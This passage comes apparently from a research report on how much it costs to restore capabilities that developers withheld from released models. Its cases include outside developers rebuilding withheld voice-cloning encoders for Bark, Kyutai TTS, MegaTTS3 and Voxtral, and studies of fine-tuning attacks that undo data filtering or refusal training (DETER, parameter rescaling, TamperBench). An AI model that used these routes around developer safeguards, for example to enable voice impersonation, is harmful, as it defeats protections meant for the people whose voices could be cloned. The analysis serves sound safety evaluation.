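No one has compiled a dataset of restorations that includes failed attempts. The closest evidence comes from the development of new models, where a few groups have counted nearly everything. Building a new model is a larger job than restoring one capability, so the ratios below don't apply directly to restorations, but they show how much a final-run figure can leave out.

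The well-known published cost of DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covers only part of the project. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. According to the report, this includes only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see whether it matters. The report doesn't give a cost for the excluded work.

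DeepSeek's breakdown includes only $10,000 for post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skill from its R1 models in that stage, but the breakdown omits the cost of developing those models. Anole's small figure also leaves out the code its developers borrowed.

The Allen Institute for AI has published a much fuller account of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million and explains that this largely reflects applying the developers' best recipe, with no major new research ideas. The paper also describes some of the search for that recipe. To choose a learning rate for one stage of fine-tuning, the developers ran four candidates on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, which comes to 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000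 at $2 an hour.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the compute used for the whole Olmo 3 project. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. The whole project took 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, excluding another 4.9 million hours spent generating training data on a different type of processor.

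The ratio of total compute to compute for the final runs varied greatly between stages. In pretraining, development took 68.5% of the compute, so the total was about 3 times what the final runs used. In every post-training stage, development took more than 91%, so the total was at least 11 times what the final runs used. In the stage that trains the model to prefer better answers, development took 97.1%, so the total was about 34 times what the final runs used.

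Restoration is probably more like post-training than pretraining, because it also starts from a trained model and often ends with a short run. When the final run is short, a few experiments of similar length can easily cost more than the run itself. If the whole project had used 11 times as much compute as the $79 protein run, its compute would have cost nearly $900. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has published the real total.

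For earlier Olmo models, Morrison, Na and colleagues estimated that development had about half as much environmental impact as training, which makes development about a third of the total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell describe this figure as about half of total compute. Researchers can easily confuse "half of training" with "half of the total", so anyone who publishes such a ratio should give both quantities.

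Kyutai's logs for Moshi show an even larger gap. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning took 71%. The ratio of total compute to the final run depended heavily on how new the work was. It was about 6.5 for the fairly standard text model that Kyutai used as a starting point and about 40 for the main speech model, which had few precedents.

But a restorer might not need everything in these totals. About 11% of Moshi's compute went to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after Kyutai had finished training the final model. Someone who only wanted a working model could skip most of that. López-Rauhut and colleagues also suggest that Moshi's ratio is high partly because Kyutai was a new lab and built everything from scratch. Older labs can build on earlier projects whose compute isn't included in the count.

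A whole project can cost far more than a single training run. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs from one of their award-winning 2018 papers, about a model that analyzes sentence structure. A single training run took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 on rented processors. The whole project took 4,789 jobs over about six months, the shortest of which crashed after three minutes, and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Hardware and methods have changed a lot since then, but a cheap final run can still follow thousands of others.

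Evidence from companies is less direct. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. For the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3% over later twelve-month periods. The Chinese companies had disclosed their total spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from what was known about each model.

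| Project or company | Final runs as a share of compute | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-analysis model, 2018 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Moshi, main speech model | about 2.5% | 40 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8 |
| Moshi, text model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The company figures are shares of spending, and the others are shares of GPU-hours. The company totals also include basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the remainder isn't all failed attempts at the released models.

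OpenAI's total is particularly uncertain. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, relied on press reports about OpenAI's investor documents, which included projections for the end of 2024. The reported costs were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. Final runs account for 9.6% of that total, or would account for about 12% without the doubling, so most of the spending went to other work in either case.

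### The case for the final run

People who follow a published recipe don't have to repeat the search, so the $80 price of the final run may be exactly right for them. Quoting them $1,600, which includes the search, would be as misleading as quoting $80 to the first restorer, who had to pay for it.

The cost of the search also matters less as more people use the result. Suppose the first restorer spends $1,600 and 99 others then follow the recipe for $80 each. The average cost per person is about $95, much closer to the price of the final run than to that of the original project.

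Denain and Wu apply similar reasoning to AI companies. A company behind the leaders can learn what works from them, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, its share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

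Moshi allows a more direct test. After building the main model, Kyutai made a variant to generate spoken training data, with slightly different later training. The final run took 0.9% of the post-training compute for the main model and 10.6% for the variant, so total post-training compute was about 110 times the final run for the main model and about 9 times for the variant. Knowing what worked evidently saved a lot of compute, although the same team built both models and already had the software.

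The variant still cost 9 times as much as its final run, because Kyutai was adapting a method instead of repeating it exactly. Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning their finished model for a new dataset would take 24 runs and cost $1,238 to $4,205 at their prices, compared with $52 to $175 for one run. So the final-run price is a good estimate for someone who copies a restoration exactly, but often much too low for someone who applies the method to a different model.

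If a developer withholds a different component next time, even less of the old search may carry over. Anole's recipe for repairing an output layer, for example, would be little help in replacing a missing voice encoder.

### Which question each figure answers

The figures disagree mainly because they answer different questions. The table uses the two hypothetical examples from above.

| Figure | Example | Question it answers |
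|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | $80 | What will it cost to repeat a published restoration exactly? |
| Cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success | $1,600 | How much should the first restorer expect to spend, if every attempt has the same chance? |
| Mean spending of the successful groups | $500 | What did restoration cost those who managed it? |
| Spending of all groups divided by successes | $8,500 | How much did everyone together spend for each success? |

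None of these directly answers the question a developer might care about most, which is how likely it is that somebody will restore the capability. A high cost per success is less reassuring than it sounds when many people are trying. Suppose that the constant-rate estimate of $8,500 is right and that ten new groups each have only $500 to spend. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - e^{-5{,}000/8{,}500} \approx 0.44$$

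No group in this example spends more than $500, so a developer who assumed that restoring the capability required someone with $8,500 would be wrong almost half the time.

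## Whether the released parts can supply the missing paired data

People who measure restoration by compute can reply that the team unable to buy paired data for a voice encoder still has the rest of the model and may be able to run it to make the pairs. Each pair would then require only computing time, and data would no longer be a separate scarce input.

Text-to-speech models are a good test of this reply. Many can clone a person's voice from a recording and read new text in it. An encoder turns the recording into a representation of the voice, and the rest of the model, the synthesizer, uses that representation to speak. Developers who worry about impersonation can publish the synthesizer with some ready-made voices and withhold the encoder.

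### Why some models can make their own pairs

Suppose that generating one pair takes g GPU-hours. The definition of restoration cost becomes

$$R(q) = \min \left( p_C\,(C + gD) + w H \right)$$

and the price of data, p_D, has disappeared. All that remains is compute and labor.

g can be tiny. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model from Mistral. When one H200 runs 32 requests at once, each request takes 0.302 seconds per second of speech, so the GPU produces about 106 seconds of speech every second. At that speed, 100,000 ten-second recordings would take about 2.6 GPU-hours, or $13 at $5 per GPU-hour.

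The restorer needs recordings paired with their matching voice representations. Bark, MegaTTS3 and Voxtral TTS generate this kind of representation as a step in producing sound, so anyone who runs them can save both the representation and the recording. Kyutai TTS uses the voice embedding only as an input. It can generate any number of recordings from a known embedding, but it doesn't produce embeddings for new voices.

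### Generating the pairs with Bark

Suno released Bark in 2023. According to an early description reposted in Indie Hackers' *bark text to speech ai voice cloning app*, Bark can fully clone voices, and Suno limited the audio prompts to reduce misuse.

Bark first converts text into semantic tokens, which roughly represent what the speaker says, and then converts those into sound in two stages. To clone a voice, it needs a sample of that voice in the form each stage uses. Users could already convert an ordinary recording into the forms used by the two sound stages, but they had no way to extract semantic tokens from it.

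A developer with the username GitMylo kept a public log, *how bark works*, of attempts to solve this. The usual workaround was to give Bark a transcript of the recording. Bark then generated semantic tokens for a random speaker reading the same words, and the clone worked only if the real speaker talked like the random one.

GitMylo tried using a separate model to convert the voice in Bark's output. The results were decent but less good for some voices and accents. GitMylo also looked for a public encoder that matched Bark's but didn't find one. The closest attempt produced vectors of the right size but the wrong tokens.

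The approach that worked used pairs made with Bark itself. GitMylo had predicted that making them would be "really easy, but also very time consuming", as one would expect when compute replaces data. But pairs alone were probably not enough. The log had listed them as an option from the start, along with training a whole network to use them. GitMylo eventually trained a smaller component instead, which translates the features of HuBERT, an existing public speech model, into Bark's tokens.

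The work seems to have gone quickly. RepositoryStats' *gitmylo / bark-voice-cloning-HuBERT-quantizer* dates the code repository to 11 May 2023, and the upload history of GitMylo's *bark-voice-cloning* (2023) lists a version trained for 23 passes through the data, uploaded on 21 May. We don't know how many hours GitMylo worked in those ten days, and some of the unsuccessful attempts probably came before the repository existed.

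The log is more useful than most restoration reports because it describes what failed. But it doesn't include GPU-hours, working hours or the number of pairs, so even the amount of compute used to make up for the missing data is unknown.

It doesn't include a test score either. GitMylo judged that the cloned voices could be very convincing, with some limitations. shidenkai0, in *improved-bark-voice-cloning*, later retrained the component and reported higher quality and more consistent cloning, which suggests that the first version had left some of Bark's ability unused. Most later users did not have to repeat the search. The *Bark* page in the documentation for Coqui TTS, a speech library that supports the model, credits GitMylo with the solution.

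### Pairs that the developer published

The lab Kyutai released Kyutai TTS in July 2025 without its encoder. Kyutai (2025) said in the announcement that it withheld the encoder to prevent abuse, and explained on the model's page that it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent.

Kyutai published hundreds of voice recordings paired with their embeddings because it wanted users to have plenty of voices to choose from. Without these, pairs would probably have been scarce, since Kyutai TTS could not produce the embeddings of new voices. The collection includes 107 speakers from EARS, a research data set, and 228 volunteers who donated their voices between June 2025 and February 2026. For some recordings, Kyutai also made a cleaned-up version with its own embedding.

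jspaulsen, in *Unmute Encoder*, used these embeddings to train a replacement encoder. The training took 500 steps, which amounted to 83.33 passes through the data, or six steps per pass. If each step used B pairs, the number of pairs n was roughly in the range

$$5B < n \le 6B$$

jspaulsen doesn't give B. A common choice of 64 would mean 321 to 384 pairs, which fits the size of Kyutai's collection and comes to about an hour of speech at ten seconds per recording. The compute was almost certainly small too. Even at ten seconds per step, the run would have finished in 83 minutes.

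A few hundred pairs may have been enough because jspaulsen based the replacement on Mimi, a public audio encoder that Kyutai had built for its other models, and trained only a small component on top of it.

The number of pairs also understates the amount of data. The embedding of a ten-second recording has 125 time steps of 512 numbers each, so 384 pairs would contain 48,000 matched time steps. Neighboring steps are similar, so they are less informative than 48,000 independent examples, but they are still far more than 384.

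The replacement encoder took 500 training steps, but it is much less clear how well it works. jspaulsen reports a "best metric" of 0.179 without defining it, and gives no listening test or speaker-similarity score. After 83 passes through such a small collection, the encoder may have memorized the training voices and may do badly on others. Kyutai had published a speaker-similarity score of 77.1 for the full system in English, so a fair test was possible.

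Kyutai had offered the published voices as an alternative to releasing the encoder, and they became the training data for replacing it. A developer who publishes only the synthesizer and a few embeddings would give a restorer much less training data, but users would also have fewer voices.

ByteDance did something similar with MegaTTS3, released on 22 March 2025, according to the project page, *MegaTTS 3* (2025). ByteDance withheld the encoder, citing security issues, and published ready-made representations of some voices. It also invited users to submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and said it would publish representations of the voices that passed a safety check.

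This queue worked like controlled access to the encoder. Every clip that ByteDance approved added a pair to the public supply, but users had to wait. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc objected that withholding the encoder limited people's ability to study and use the model.

MegaTTS3 could also have supplied pairs by itself. Its synthesizer generates a representation and a public decoder turns it into sound, so each sound clip comes with its matching representation. mrfakename's copy of the audio component, *wavvae*, contains the decoder file but no encoder.

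By about July 2025, roughly four months after the release, the developer ACoderPassBy had shared an unofficial encoder. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demo that uses it, says the result works pretty well in some specific cases but is by no means the best option. In *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, drbaph combined the encoder with the rest of the model and linked to a one-click installer.

Neither page explains how ACoderPassBy made the encoder, what data it needed or how long it took. It isn't clear whether ACoderPassBy used ByteDance's published representations, pairs from the model or something else, and no public record of the resources used seems to exist. The episode shows that withholding the encoder delayed public voice cloning with MegaTTS3 by only a few months, but not that the work took few resources.

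### Searching for a voice without any pairs

A restorer can also do without pairs by searching for one voice at a time. A program starts with some voice representation, compares the synthesized speech with the target recording, and adjusts the representation to bring the two voices closer. In general form, the search looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \, L\big(G(z, t),\, x\big)$$

where z is the voice representation, t is any text, G(z, t) is the speech that the synthesizer produces from them, x is the target recording and L measures how different the two voices are. The search doesn't produce an encoder, so each new voice requires another search.

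Someone has tried this with Voxtral TTS, which Mistral released in March 2026. Mistral's announcement, *Voxtral TTS*, describes the audio component as a symmetric encoder and decoder with 300 million parameters in total, so the encoder would have about 150 million, less than 4% of the whole model.

Mistral left those parameters out of the public files. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, warns that trying to clone a voice from a recording produces an error because they are missing. Mistral's page, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, offers 20 preset voices and directs people who want to customize a voice to the company's AI Studio. It gives no reason for the omission.

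The reason may be partly commercial. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that the public license excludes commercial use, for which Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters.

Towards Data Science's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* describes a search for the audio codes that the encoder would have produced. The search took about an hour on an Apple M-series computer for eight seconds of audio, and it made approximate voice cloning possible. Voxtral represents each second of audio as 12.5 frames of 37 codes, so the program had to find 3,700 codes. That took about 450 seconds of computing per second of audio, while the missing encoder could presumably encode the whole clip in well under a second.

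*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (Kim, 2026) tested the same general idea much more thoroughly on SupertonicTTS, a smaller model released with ten preset voices and no encoder. Cloning each voice took about 90 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Kim cloned the voices of 147 speakers and had each clone read 100 sentences that the search had not used.

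Kim measured speaker similarity on a scale where recordings of different people average 0.100 and two recordings of the same person typically score 0.680. The clones averaged 0.419, compared with 0.129 for the preset voices the searches started from. A voice-verification system with an error rate of about 1% on real recordings accepted 52% of the clones as the target speaker.

The 90-second figure is an average that depends on cloning many voices together. Kim ran the first stage on 16 speakers at once, averaging about half a minute per speaker, so the whole batch took roughly eight minutes. Someone who wanted a single voice might still wait several minutes. The figure also leaves out the time Kim spent adapting the released software, choosing a way to compare voices and testing the results.

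Kim concludes that withholding the encoder made the capability less convenient to use but did not remove it. That is a little too strong, because the verification system rejected nearly half of the clones. It is also unclear how close the clones came to the full system, because outsiders can't run the withheld encoder on the same recordings to compare. Kim's other conclusion, that people should judge a partial release by what its released parts already determine, is a good rule for developers.

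The Voxtral search took 40 times as long as Kim reported for SupertonicTTS, but that doesn't make Voxtral 40 times better protected, because the two projects used different hardware and models of different sizes. SupertonicTTS also represents a voice with numbers that can change smoothly, while Voxtral uses codes limited to fixed values, which are harder to adjust gradually.

The table compares what restorers reported for the five models.

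| Model | Result | Source of pairs | Reported effort | Evidence of quality | Main gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | Reusable encoder | Generated with Bark | 23 passes through the data | Restorer's own judgment | Number of pairs, GPU-hours, working hours |
| Kyutai TTS | Reusable encoder | Published by Kyutai | 500 steps | An undefined metric | Hardware, time, performance on new voices |
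| MegaTTS3 | Reusable encoder | Unknown | None | A demo and a modest description | Nearly everything |
| Voxtral TTS | One voice at a time | None needed | About 1 hour for 8 seconds of audio | Described as approximate | Cost of a reusable encoder |
| SupertonicTTS | One voice at a time | None needed | About 90 GPU-seconds per voice | Tests on 147 speakers | Development time and failed attempts |

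### The cost of one voice and the cost of an encoder

The hour for Voxtral and the 500 steps for Kyutai TTS measure different things. The first bought one voice, and the second bought a tool that anyone can apply to any number of voices, assuming it works. Suppose a search costs a per voice, while an encoder costs B to build and b each time someone uses it. For n voices, the encoder is cheaper when

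$$n > \frac{B}{a - b}$$

If building an encoder took 4 GPU-hours and running it took almost no compute, it would use less compute in total than a 90-second search for each voice once there were more than 160 voices. The 4 GPU-hours is an illustrative figure taken from Anole, since none of the three encoder projects published one. Including labor would greatly raise the break-even number of voices if only the encoder required it, but both methods take skilled work to develop.

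Once an encoder is public, cloning another voice takes almost no computing time. With a published search method, each new voice still takes the full computing time. But a restorer can share the representation that the search found for a voice, and anyone can then use that voice without repeating the search.

The figure that matters to a developer depends on the misuse. Someone who wants to impersonate one speaker needs only one voice, and 90 seconds of GPU time would cost about 5 cents at $2 an hour. A company that wants to offer cloning to thousands of customers would much prefer an encoder.

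The 5 cents is also the price of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The verification system accepted 52% of Kim's clones, so each accepted voice took about 174 GPU-seconds on average. The earlier formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply here, because a voice that fails once may be difficult for this model to imitate and could fail every time.

The cost of replacing an encoder also differs from the cost of building a new audio component. *Voxtral Codec PyTorch*, by rishikksh20, provides code based on Mistral's description but no trained weights. Its example training run has 400,000 steps of eight four-second clips, or about 3,600 hours of audio. That run would train a new encoder and decoder together, and they would develop their own codes. Those codes would not work with the released Voxtral model, so even a successful run would not restore voice cloning to it.

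People who only want to clone a voice may not need to restore the withheld capability. Kyutai released another model, Pocket TTS, in January 2026, and according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, users who run it on their own machines can clone a voice from any audio sample. Willison reports in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* that Alibaba's Qwen team also open-sourced a family of models that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

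Restoring cloning to Kyutai TTS therefore costs more than getting cloning from some other open model. The cost of restoring it matters mainly to people who want a particular feature of Kyutai TTS, such as its ability to start speaking before it has received the full text.

### Data that the released parts cannot supply

Pairs generated by a model cover only the voices and languages it already produces. Bark could invent random speakers, which probably gave GitMylo many different voices. Even so, GitMylo's *bark voice cloning HuBERT quantizer* notes that common voices usually work better than complex ones. Other developers made new sets of pairs to train versions for Polish and German.

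Voxtral comes with only 20 preset voices. A restorer could generate thousands of hours of speech from them and still have little variety, so the 100,000 recordings estimated to cost $13 may be much less useful than their number suggests. An encoder trained on those pairs might work perfectly on the preset voices but fail on all others. If so, the restorer would need more voices, and more compute would help only if the model could generate them.

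Generated recordings may also be cleaner than real ones. GitMylo advises users to choose clear speech from one speaker with no odd background noise. Kim's search used real recordings directly, but its clones still kept just 86% of the presets' predicted naturalness when volunteers had made the recordings outside a studio, compared with 98% for studio recordings.

In all five cases, the synthesizer could still produce many voices, and the restorer only had to find a way to specify a new one, so running the released parts could replace data from the developer. This approach would work much less well for the filtered protein models. A model that has never trained on viral proteins can generate any number of sequences that look viral, but they would reflect its own poor predictions, and training on them would add no new information about viruses. Generated data also cannot replace laboratory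 measurements that nobody has made.

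## How the recovery threshold and the tester's tuning change the figure

The search for a SupertonicTTS voice took about 90 GPU-seconds, and a verification system accepted about half of the resulting clones. A prankster might consider the capability fully restored, but someone who has to pass a bank's voice check on the first try would not. A better or worse clone would take a different amount of compute.

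The restoration cost, R(q), depends on the recovery threshold q. Most restorers publish the cost at only one threshold, often without saying which. The figure also depends on how hard the tester searched for a method that needs less compute, data or expertise.

### Where to set the threshold

A convenient scale for quality is the share of the gap that a restorer has closed:

$$g = \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{twin}} - s_0}$$

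Here s is the restored model's score, s_0 is the released model's score, and s_twin is the score of an otherwise identical model with nothing withheld. The released model has g = 0, and a restored model that matches the twin's score has g = 1.

The lowest possible threshold is any visible sign that the capability works, which Anole reached as soon as it drew a recognizable picture. This threshold is reasonable when even poor output is enough to do harm, but it is a poor measure of how much of the original ability came back.

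Closing half the gap is more informative and still takes fairly little data. In the Rust experiment described earlier, the model closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens and nine tenths of it after 341 million, so the next 40 percentage points took about 35 times as much text as the first 50.

The top of the curve is also harder to measure. An error of one percentage point in g would change the estimated cost by about 6% between half and three quarters of the gap, and by about 15% between three quarters and nine tenths. Scores also fluctuate during training, so a team that tests often and stops the first time its model matches the twin will sometimes stop on a lucky result.

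Using parity as the threshold, as was done for the protein models, avoids having to pick a number. But a model can reach parity on one measure while remaining far from it on another, and it can lose other abilities in the process.

### Parity on text and parity on tasks

*DETER*, from the Swiss university EPFL, trained language models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine again standing in for dangerous knowledge. It first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

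To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered twin ("PubMed parity"). At that point they tested how well it predicted the correct answers to medical, biology and general questions. The table shows the results for models with 521 million parameters. Each pair gives the model's loss in excess of the twin's, first before fine-tuning and then at PubMed parity.

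| Safeguard | PubMed tokens to parity | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.12 million | 1.37 → 1.54 | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.15 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.18 million | 2.64 → 2.34 | 0.73 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| RMU, applied after filtering and training | 0.16 million | 5.35 → 1.63 | 1.12 → 0.67 | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| Filtering plus suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 → 2.32 | 0.80 → 1.18 | 0.28 → 0.71 |

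After about three steps of fine-tuning, the model trained on filtered documents matched its twin on PubMed text but was slightly worse at medical questions than before. The fine-tuning probably taught it how PubMed articles are written, and the twin had no comparable practice. A tester who set the recovery threshold on PubMed text would therefore count the capability as restored, even though the model had not improved at answering medical questions.

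Parity on text can still be useful. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the restored protein models and their twin further on laboratory measurements, the restored models performed about as well as the twin, so in that case the parity extended beyond text. A second test like this is needed to establish that, because parity on text alone doesn't show it.

The last row also shows that restoring one capability can harm others. By the time the suppressed model reached PubMed parity, its excess loss on general questions had grown from 0.28 to 0.71. It would have failed a threshold that required parity in medicine without further harm elsewhere. The cost of meeting that stricter threshold is unknown, but it is at least the cost of reaching parity in medicine alone.

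### When no unrestricted twin is public

Developers who withhold a capability rarely publish the version that has it. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model on viral genomes. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap the fine-tuning closed.

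The developer's own published score is the easiest substitute. Meta reported 0.39 on GenEval for the full Chameleon, and Kyutai a speaker similarity of 77.1 for its full system. These are good targets if the restorer can repeat the test exactly, with the same prompts or recordings.

Real data can sometimes provide the upper limit for measuring recovery. In the SupertonicTTS experiment, the search raised speaker similarity from 0.129 to 0.419. Two real recordings of one person typically score 0.680, so the search closed about 53% of the gap. The share of the withheld capability it recovered is probably higher, because the withheld encoder is unlikely to produce clones as close to the speaker as a second real recording.

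A researcher with more money can train the twin. Pretraining the largest protein model cost about $19,000 at the prices used earlier, so the twin cost around 240 times as much as the restoration it was used to measure. Training small twins and extrapolating to larger models is cheaper but risky. Filtering had almost 30 times as large an effect on viral proteins in the largest protein model as in the smallest, so a researcher who relied on the smallest would have badly underestimated the gap.

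The remaining option is a fixed level of performance on a task that matters, such as passing a particular voice check. This needs no twin and is closest to what a developer worries about. However, someone has to justify the level, which is not yet possible for biological models. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark connects scores like theirs to real-world risk.

### A measured cost is an upper bound

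Once the threshold is fixed, a tester tries some methods and keeps the cheapest one that works. If M is the set of methods and settings the tester tried, and c_m(q) is the cost of reaching q with method m, the measured cost is

$$\hat{R}(q) = \min_{m \in M} c_m(q) \ge R(q)$$

Trying more methods can lower the measured cost but never raise it. A measured cost of $79 is therefore an upper bound, and Maiwald and colleagues say that cheaper methods than theirs plausibly exist. If no method in M reaches the threshold, the measured cost is infinite, but that only means this tester did not find a method that works.

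*DETER* tunes its attack with unusual care for a paper testing its own safeguard. Its main models were pretrained with an optimizer called Muon, and fine-tuning them with the more common AdamW proved slower. A tester who used AdamW out of habit would have made the safeguard look stronger than it was, so the paper uses Muon for both stages.

They also tried several learning rates on each model and kept the one that reached PubMed parity in the fewest steps. For every model, the next lower and next higher rates they tried took more steps or never reached parity within the run.

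They then expressed resistance as a ratio, dividing the tokens needed to restore the suppressed model by the tokens needed to restore a model with filtering alone. As model size increased from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, the ratio rose from about 3 to 4, 13.5 and then 20. Using a ratio cancels out anything that slows both restorations by the same factor, such as poorly chosen text.

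The amounts behind the headline ratio are small. At the largest size, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed one 2.09 million, or about a fifth of a cent and four cents at the conversion used earlier. The filtered model needed two or three training steps and the suppressed one 51, so a difference of one step changes the ratio from 17 to about 26. Averaging over three fine-tuning runs helps, but the researchers pretrained each model only once. They also used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, so the ratio's rise from 3 to 20 does not come from identical settings.

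The choice of optimizer also changes the ratio. For models with 113 million parameters, pretrained and fine-tuned with AdamW, suppression increased the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3. Some other settings also differed, so the optimizer may not explain all of the difference.

### Identical models that learn at different speeds

A ratio cancels the tester's choices only if they affect both models in the same way. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this cancellation can fail. Its argument concerns parameterisation, the particular set of numbers a developer uses to represent a model.

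Many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a tiny model's output is the product of two weights, f = ab. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart. But a training step adjusts each weight in proportion to the other one, and the resulting change in the output is approximately

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, L'(f)\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

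where η is the learning rate and L′(f) is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. For the first pair a² + b² is 2, and for the second it is about 100. The second model therefore learns about 50 times as fast at the same learning rate.

Transformers contain groups of weights that affect the output only through their products, so the same thing can happen in a language model. In general, if replacing the weights θ with Aθ leaves the outputs unchanged, plain gradient descent on the new weights is equivalent to

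$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

on the old ones. The choice of A doesn't change what the model can do at release, but it does change how quickly fine-tuning works.

Rosati and colleagues use this to challenge a common argument for filtering, that a model will be slow to learn a skill if its weights hold no information about it. Rescaling changes how fast the model learns without changing the information in its weights. Any guarantee based only on that information must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that a restorer can reach.

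They also construct a model for which such a guarantee would be almost worthless. The input X is either 1 or −1, the right answer is X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and gives the model a perfect score.

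For evidence from a real model, they fine-tuned the strongly filtered and the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps on multiple-choice questions about the withheld subject, with and without rescaling. They kept 100 questions aside for testing, on which guessing would score 25%. The table gives averages over three runs, with medians in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% in training |
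|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling took one pass over some of the weights and needed no extra data or training. It made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one, and made the unfiltered model look at least as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the original durability results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

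That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of regained knowledge, rescaling only narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6, and these numbers are rough because there were only 100 questions. Rosati and colleagues also did not test an unfiltered model rescaled to learn quickly. By their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning version of each model, and rescaling the unfiltered one might have restored its lead.

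The experiment also differs from the original in using 1,172 questions instead of 305 million tokens of scientific papers, and in using plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate. Tuning the learning rate can sometimes undo the effect of rescaling. In another experiment by the same researchers, which trained only a small component on top of a frozen model, rescaling was exactly equivalent to changing the learning rate.

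In a third experiment, on a small language model called BERT-Tiny, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, even when using the best of three learning rates. But the model did best at the highest rate tested both with and without rescaling, so a still higher rate might have changed the comparison.

The paper's closing discussion is more cautious. It presents the result as a limit on what information alone can guarantee and acknowledges that filtering can still slow a restorer down. This seems right, but it also means that the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin partly reflects the weights as released and the tester's choice of optimizer.

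### Forty trials for every attack

If the tester's choices matter this much, one remedy is to standardize them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a shared set of tests, *TamperBench*, for this purpose. They found that developers of defenses had used such different tests that nobody could compare the results. None of three common safety tests had been used on more than one of four well-known defenses.

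They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have broken the best defenses within several hundred steps. Some of this gap may come from a difference in units. In the August 2026 version of the review, the larger figure is in training examples and the smaller one is in steps. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples is 625 steps. Even so, outside testers have repeatedly broken defenses designed to withstand fine-tuning.

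TamperBench can also test models with filtered training data, but Hossain and colleagues' experiments cover only refusals, so their results concern capabilities that a developer has suppressed through training. The toolkit includes nine kinds of attack. For eight of them, it runs 40 trials on each model, varying the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps (up to 1,024), and uses earlier scores to choose the next settings. The ninth needs seven or eight times as much compute per run, so Hossain and colleagues used fixed settings for it.

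The testers first discard any of the 40 trials that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. From the rest, they keep the one that makes the model most compliant with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the 10% limit, the search can pick a model that complies with every request but does very poorly on the knowledge test. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

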